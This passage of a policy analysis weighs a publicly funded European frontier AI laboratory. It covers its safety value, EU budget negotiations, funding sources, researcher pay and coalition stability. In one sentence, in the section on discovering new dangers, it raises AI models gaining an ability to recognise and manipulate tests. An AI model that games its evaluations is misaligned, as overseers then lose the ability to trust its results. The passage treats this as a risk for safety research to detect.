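Belfield also ranks three ways of building advanced AI: private companies, a single national government, and an American-led project with allies and companies. The allied project comes first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness, and avoiding both misuse and a race. It comes second to a national project for security against theft, and last for feasibility. Companies come last for safety because they face competition and do not bear all the harm they might cause.

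These rankings are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could lead to war and weaker safety practices, which supports the low marks for national projects.

The allied project's high ratings would not apply to a European laboratory. Belfield expects that project to be safer partly because it would bring the largest training runs together in one place and have a clear lead. Without the United States, allies could combine Dutch chip-making machines, British and Canadian researchers and cheap Nordic electricity, but Belfield considers this a second-best option. East Asian countries that make chips might not join because they depend on American military protection.

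Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It proposes a project modelled on Intelsat in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The resulting lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

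Most of the benefit in this proposal comes from creating a monopoly that no single country dominates. The note mentions an "Airbus for AGI" without the United States only as a threat that could persuade Washington to negotiate. It also warns that bureaucracy could make even the American-led project fall behind. A European developer would face that bureaucracy without having a monopoly, so the case for it has to depend on what it could do while behind the leading labs.

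### What could a developer do from a few months behind?

| Purpose | Acceptable lag |
|---|---|
| Replacing foreign models after a cut-off | Several months |
| Studying how training produces unsafe behaviour | Several months |
| Showing that strict safety conditions are workable | Several months, if the model is capable enough to need them |
| Defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks | No further behind than the attackers |
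| Discovering new dangers before companies release them | None |
| Gaining time for everyone by slowing down | None; it would need a lead |

Safety researchers can often study an existing open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, instead of paying to train a new one. But a public laboratory that trained its own model could also keep copies from every stage of training, find when a dangerous behaviour appeared, and repeat the run with one change. Apertus allows this kind of work, but it was years behind the frontier when it was released. A model that was equally open but only six months behind would let researchers do this work near the frontier, which they cannot do now.

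Safety research would still reduce the risk if companies responded to it by racing faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. But one small laboratory could hardly raise the whole field's productivity by 25% unless it found a method everyone else had missed.

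Discovering new dangers requires access to the newest models, and testers inside the leading companies can get that access much more cheaply than a rival developer can. Some signs of danger, such as a new ability to recognise and manipulate tests, may appear only in those models. A publicly funded laboratory could still help by teaching people what happens during a large training run and where a company might hide a problem.

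*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, likewise prioritizes guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI over building it at home, because of the cost. Europe could combine such access with a laboratory a few months behind, as a fallback if the guarantee failed. But the laboratory would have to avoid falling further behind. If it opened six months behind and lost another 3.6 months each year, it would be a year behind after about 20 months.

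## Who would keep paying, and could the coalition hold together?

EFAI's founders have announced five years of funding. To keep operating after that, the laboratory would probably need support from the EU's next long-term budget, which covers 2028 to 2034. Governments failed to agree on that budget in November 2026.

### The EU's next budget

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a long-term EU budget of nearly €2 trillion, or 1.26% of the EU's expected national income. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, €168 billion of this would repay pandemic borrowing. AI money would come mainly from a new fund, which the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund* puts at €234.3 billion, including €51.5 billion for "digital leadership". Some reports put the fund at about €410 billion because they include the Horizon Europe research programme.

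Much of this money is not new, since the fund would combine 14 existing ones, according to *European competitiveness fund* (Hallak, 2025). It also does not reserve a sum for AI. In April 2026 national officials were still discussing which digital technologies to support, according to Agence Europe's *European Competitiveness Fund*. In November, Yann LeCun and 58 other scientists and executives asked for a dedicated AI budget in a letter. They warned that anything left out of this budget would not exist before 2035, according to *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

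On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed a smaller budget of €1.78 trillion. The part that includes competitiveness would get about 16% less than the Commission planned. Competitiveness spending would still rise by 120% compared with the current budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). The European Parliament must approve the budget, and its negotiators rejected Costa's total as too low. Its industry committee asked for €264 billion for the Competitiveness Fund.

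The leaders' summit broke up early on 27 November. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that seven countries wanted a smaller budget and a group of 17 wanted to protect farm and regional subsidies. Among EFAI's founders, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands belong to the first group, and Italy and Poland to the second. Germany also tied its support to an unrelated demand that all 27 countries help finance a loan to Ukraine.

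Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. President Macron says that if they fail, France could not conclude the talks before its presidential election in April and May 2027, and his successor would take over in the second half of the year. One candidate, Marine Le Pen, has promised to halve France's net contribution. If governments miss the deadline, the EU treaties keep the old spending limits in force, but the Competitiveness Fund cannot start without its own law.

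If the digital money also shrank by 16%, about €43 billion would remain for seven years. A laboratory would have to compete for it with chips, cloud computing, cybersecurity and the gigafactories. If it won a tenth, it would receive about €600 million a year. That would be a large share for one institution, but only about 6% of the annual cost of Juijn and colleagues' plan.

### Other sources of money

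Joint borrowing could raise much more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a European bond for AI but acknowledges that the EU has no agreed revenue to repay another large debt. New EU revenue needs unanimous approval and national ratification, opponents would probably challenge the legal basis in court, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, rejects new EU debt.

A smaller group of member states could still borrow. The EU arranged a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027 that placed no financial obligation on the Czech Republic, Hungary or Slovakia. Enhanced cooperation, the procedure for willing countries, requires at least nine member states, so EFAI's seven founders would have to recruit two more. Borrowing €45 billion, half the amount of the Ukraine loan, at 3% interest would cost €1.35 billion a year before repaying any of the principal.

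Governments could also buy shares in a laboratory, as Leicht proposes. EU accounting rules leave a share purchase out of the deficit if the government can expect a market return, though any money it borrows for the purchase still adds to its debt. EFAI is a non-profit and has no shares to sell, so governments could buy shares only in companies that grow out of it. The same limit applies to pension funds, which also have a legal duty to their savers. They would more readily buy a data centre and rent it to the laboratory, which would spread the cost of the data centre over many years without reducing it.

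Public purchasing could in theory provide the most money. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and Brookings argues that binding orders would let suppliers raise private money against future income. Public purchasing would also avoid a fight over new taxes, because the spending is already in public budgets. In June 2026, the Commission proposed letting authorities consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services, but the proposal would not require them to buy European. World Trade Organization rules also limit preferences for local suppliers, except on grounds such as security.

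The table gives a cautious and an optimistic estimate for each source over ten years. Both estimates are illustrative, and the last column explains the optimistic one.

| Source | Cautious, € billion | Optimistic, € billion | Optimistic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget | 6 | 15 | A quarter of the reduced digital money |
| Joint borrowing | 0 | 45 | Half the size of the Ukraine loan |
| National budgets | 3 | 25 | EFAI's founders pay 0.02% of GDP a year |
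| Public equity | 1 | 5 | As much as the whole Scaleup Europe Fund |
| Pension funds | 0 | 9 | 0.3% of roughly €3 trillion in assets |
| Private partners | 2 | 5 | Three times EFAI's present commitment |
| Sales | 1 | 20 | 0.1% of EU public purchasing |
| Total | 13 | 124 | |

The optimistic total counts some money twice, because governments would repay the joint debt from the same budgets. Without borrowing, the total is €79 billion. Sales of €2 billion a year would be modest for this industry, at about 3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

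### What members could afford

The next table shows three budgets as shares of GDP: €1 billion over five years for EFAI, €30 billion over three years, and about €450 billion over four years for Leicht's project. The shares are based on annual GDP of €12.5 trillion for EFAI's founders, €19 trillion for the EU, and €22.5 trillion for the EU, Canada and Australia together.

| Total budget | Per year | EFAI's seven founders | EU | EU, Canada and Australia | Total per EU resident, if the EU paid alone |
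|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €0.2 billion | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.001% | €2 |
| €30 billion | €10 billion | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.04% | €67 |
| €450 billion | €113 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | €1,000 |

Any of these groups could afford the first two budgets. The third would cost the EU the equivalent of 44% of its entire annual budget under Costa's plan every year. Rich countries could still afford it. NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of GDP, and Germany alone created a €500 billion infrastructure fund that year, to be spent over twelve years. Both responded to needs that voters already recognised. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht doubted that any treasury would now happily buy its share of an AI project with no clear customers.

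Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost. On that estimate, the project, priced at $500 billion in June 2026, already costs $600 billion, and it would cost $700–800 billion if governments waited for a new French president.

### After the first grant

Leicht thinks a frontier model would help "for about three months", so a laboratory that spent its start-up money on one would soon need funding for the next. American companies fund new models from revenue, but a public laboratory would at first have few customers beyond governments and security-conscious companies. Leicht therefore expects members to subsidise the laboratory for the foreseeable future, much as they would a vital defence contractor.

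Chips also wear out or become too inefficient to run. Juijn and colleagues budgeted €13 billion for chips, and replacing them every four or five years would cost €2.6–3.3 billion a year. With €1.5 billion for staff and about €0.3 billion for electricity, the laboratory would need €4.4–5 billion a year after its first three years. Over the next seven years, it would need €31–35 billion, so keeping the laboratory open through its tenth year would cost about as much as starting it.

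The same calculation for Leicht's project gives about $50 billion a year, if chips and servers make up half of its data centre budget. Leicht's allowance of $3 billion for electricity looks too low, because drawing 5.5 gigawatts constantly at $80 per megawatt-hour would cost nearly $4 billion in a single year. Over ten years the project would cost about $800 billion, or €720 billion.

The optimistic funding total would therefore pay for the European laboratory almost twice over but cover only about a sixth of Leicht's. The cautious total would pay for a fifth of the European one. Even the European laboratory would not keep pace with the leaders on a flat budget. If a euro bought a third more computing power each year, the laboratory's capacity would double about every two and a half years, while OpenAI's at least tripled in each of 2024 and 2025.

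EFAI has a different renewal problem because it would use public computing centres instead of buying its own chips. If support ended after year five, it would keep its published research but lose its computing time and, soon afterwards, many of its staff. Members could prevent a sudden end by extending their commitment by a year every year, so that funding was always secured five years ahead. Researchers would then have several years' notice of a closure, which would make them easier to recruit in year four.

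### Paying and keeping researchers

The leading companies pay far more than any public employer. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and *The Wall Street Journal* later put OpenAI's average stock pay at about $1.5 million per employee that year. Leicht budgets $2.5 billion for about seven founders and another $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their companies. About 150 senior researchers would earn $5–8 million a year, which comes to $3–5 billion over four years, but Leicht budgets $10 billion for them. Leicht describes all of these budget figures as speculation.

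The salaries a public laboratory may pay depend on its legal form. Joint undertakings normally hire under the EU's staff rules, which set the highest basic salary at roughly €25,000 a month, or €300,000 a year. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a joint undertaking, but its cost estimate assumes an average of €500,000 per employee. The founding regulation would have to allow an exception to the staff rules.

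An EDIC can set more of its own terms within the host country's law. Germany generally forbids bodies that depend on federal grants from paying staff more than comparable government employees, but a 2012 law lets many research institutes use private money to pay scientists more. A similar arrangement at EFAI would make the cash part of its partners' €800 million especially valuable.

Some public and non-profit laboratories have recruited well despite lower pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000–145,000 a year and hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offered them influence over government policy and early access to the companies' models. LawZero, a non-profit, started with about 15 researchers. But both needed far fewer people than a frontier developer would, and neither had to train a leading model.

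Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, is the closest precedent for EFAI. It opened in November 2023 with about €300 million from private donors and a founding team largely from Google and Meta. The next year, a team of eight built Moshi, one of the first AI systems to hold a spoken conversation in real time. In 2025 several of its founders left to start a voice company, Gradium, which opened with $70 million from investors. Kyutai showed that a European non-profit could attract such researchers, but it kept some of them for only about two years. EFAI wants its researchers to create companies, so it should expect similar departures and would need to keep training replacements.

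The EU is also trying to attract scientists in general. Tech.eu's *Choose Europe* (2026) reports that von der Leyen presented plans in December, with €700 million for research. At Leicht's average of about $3.3 million a year per technical employee, the whole sum would employ fewer than 60 people for four years.

Experienced recruits also bring their former employers' methods. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to become less useful as companies divide secrets among smaller teams. The developer would also depend on foreign AI agents, because agents now do much of the coding at leading developers. Leicht would spend $3 billion on them in the first 18 months. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building competing ones, and the American government could order other companies to do the same.

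### Who would join?

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members of a $500 billion coalition. Britain, Japan and South Korea would add researchers, money and memory chips, but all three rely on the United States for their security, and Leicht doubts they would commit. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate without full membership.

None of the four non-EU countries most often named as partners has agreed to pay for a joint frontier developer.

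- **Canada** has joined part of Horizon Europe and signed a memorandum on AI cooperation with the EU in December 2025.
- **Britain** belongs to Horizon Europe and EuroHPC. It also signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, which Washington suspended three months later over wider trade disputes.
- **Japan** signed a technology agreement with the United States in October 2025 and is backing its own project, Noetra, with 44 companies and organisations as investors. Noetra will build models for robots and industry on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and plans its main robotics model for around 2030.
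- **South Korea** signed a similar American agreement and has joined part of Horizon Europe. Its government runs a contest among Korean companies to build national models.

Japan, South Korea, the EU, Britain and Australia have also signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Australia's membership makes it a less certain partner than Leicht suggests. The EU joined in late June 2026, during or just after the Fable 5 controls. Brookings, which calls for a separate alliance of Europe, Japan and South Korea, takes this as evidence that governments turn to Washington when they have not built an alternative.

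### How members could leave, and what might stop them

The United States could undermine the project indirectly by offering one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks Britain would be an obvious target. The United States could also threaten tariffs or reduce intelligence sharing and help for Ukraine. Leicht told Reed that no clever AI policy could deal with this kind of pressure, because it depends on the countries' overall power.

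American officials have already considered demanding exclusivity. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. It would tell governments that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. It was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover a European-led laboratory.

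Members may leave without any American encouragement. If each of seven governments had an independent 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all seven would remain after ten years would be under 3% (0.95^70). On average, about four of the seven would remain. A coalition should therefore plan to survive a departure.

Under Leicht's plan, governments that leave early forfeit their shares. This gives them a good reason to stay while the shares look valuable. If the laboratory is failing, though, the shares are worth little, so the penalty is weakest when members most want to leave.

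Money paid in advance works better. Leicht wants members to commit most of the funding, staff and infrastructure in a form that a departing member cannot take back. The European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, shows that governments can accept such terms. Its members paid in about €80 billion and irrevocably promised to provide far more if necessary. But the fund keeps that capital in safe investments, while a laboratory would spend it, so governments would be giving up the money as well as the option to reverse their decision.

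They could limit that risk by paying for the first large chip order through a protected account and releasing later sums only if the laboratory kept its safety conditions. To encourage members to stay, Brookings also proposes giving them access to the shared computers and models in proportion to their continuing contributions. It recommends requiring a supermajority for large spending decisions, so that no single country can block them to win a concession. These measures would help if a change of government in one country threatened its support. They would help much less if both France and Germany left, because together they produce more than half of the founding group's GDP.

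### Spending the money elsewhere

Opponents of a new developer argue that most countries would gain more from using AI well than from building it. Leicht gives the example of a new industrial material. If an American company's AI discovers it a few months before a European company's, and each company then needs 24 months to start production, the head start may matter little. Factories, clinical trials and skilled workers would limit how much either side earned from the discovery.

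The €10 billion a year that the European plan would cost could instead buy a €20 monthly AI subscription for about 42 million workers, roughly a fifth of the EU's workforce. Governments could also spend it on electricity grids, robotics or retraining. A country that led in something AI companies needed, such as chip-making machines or advanced manufacturing, would have bargaining power without having to match each new model. Governments could offer American companies sites and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to part of their computing power.

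Brookings similarly sees little commercial reason to reproduce general-purpose models, since Chinese open-weight ones cost almost nothing to obtain. It would concentrate instead on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care who controls the system. It estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

Leicht also argues that a laboratory a few months behind would be useless as insurance, because it would fall further behind if Washington restricted access to the best models, and countries could buy the best models if access stayed open. The Fable 5 outage was too short to fit either case well. But existing open-weight models offer protection against an outage that short, provided Europe has enough chips to run them. Insurance against a short cut-off is therefore a weak reason to spend €30 billion on a new developer.

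The alternatives also have weaknesses. An access agreement gives no protection if the American government overrides it, and Leicht accepts that the United States would have an incentive to build its own versions of whatever its allies supplied. A lead of a few months could become more valuable if AI shortened the time from discovery to production. None of this spending would give safety researchers a near-frontier model whose whole training they could inspect.

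How much governments would have to give up depends on the budget. EFAI's €200 million a year would hardly affect what they could spend on access or adoption, but a €450 billion project would take money from both. Leicht's plan would also use Europe's leverage over chip-making equipment to protect its own supply of American chips, which would leave Europe less to bargain with for access to American models.
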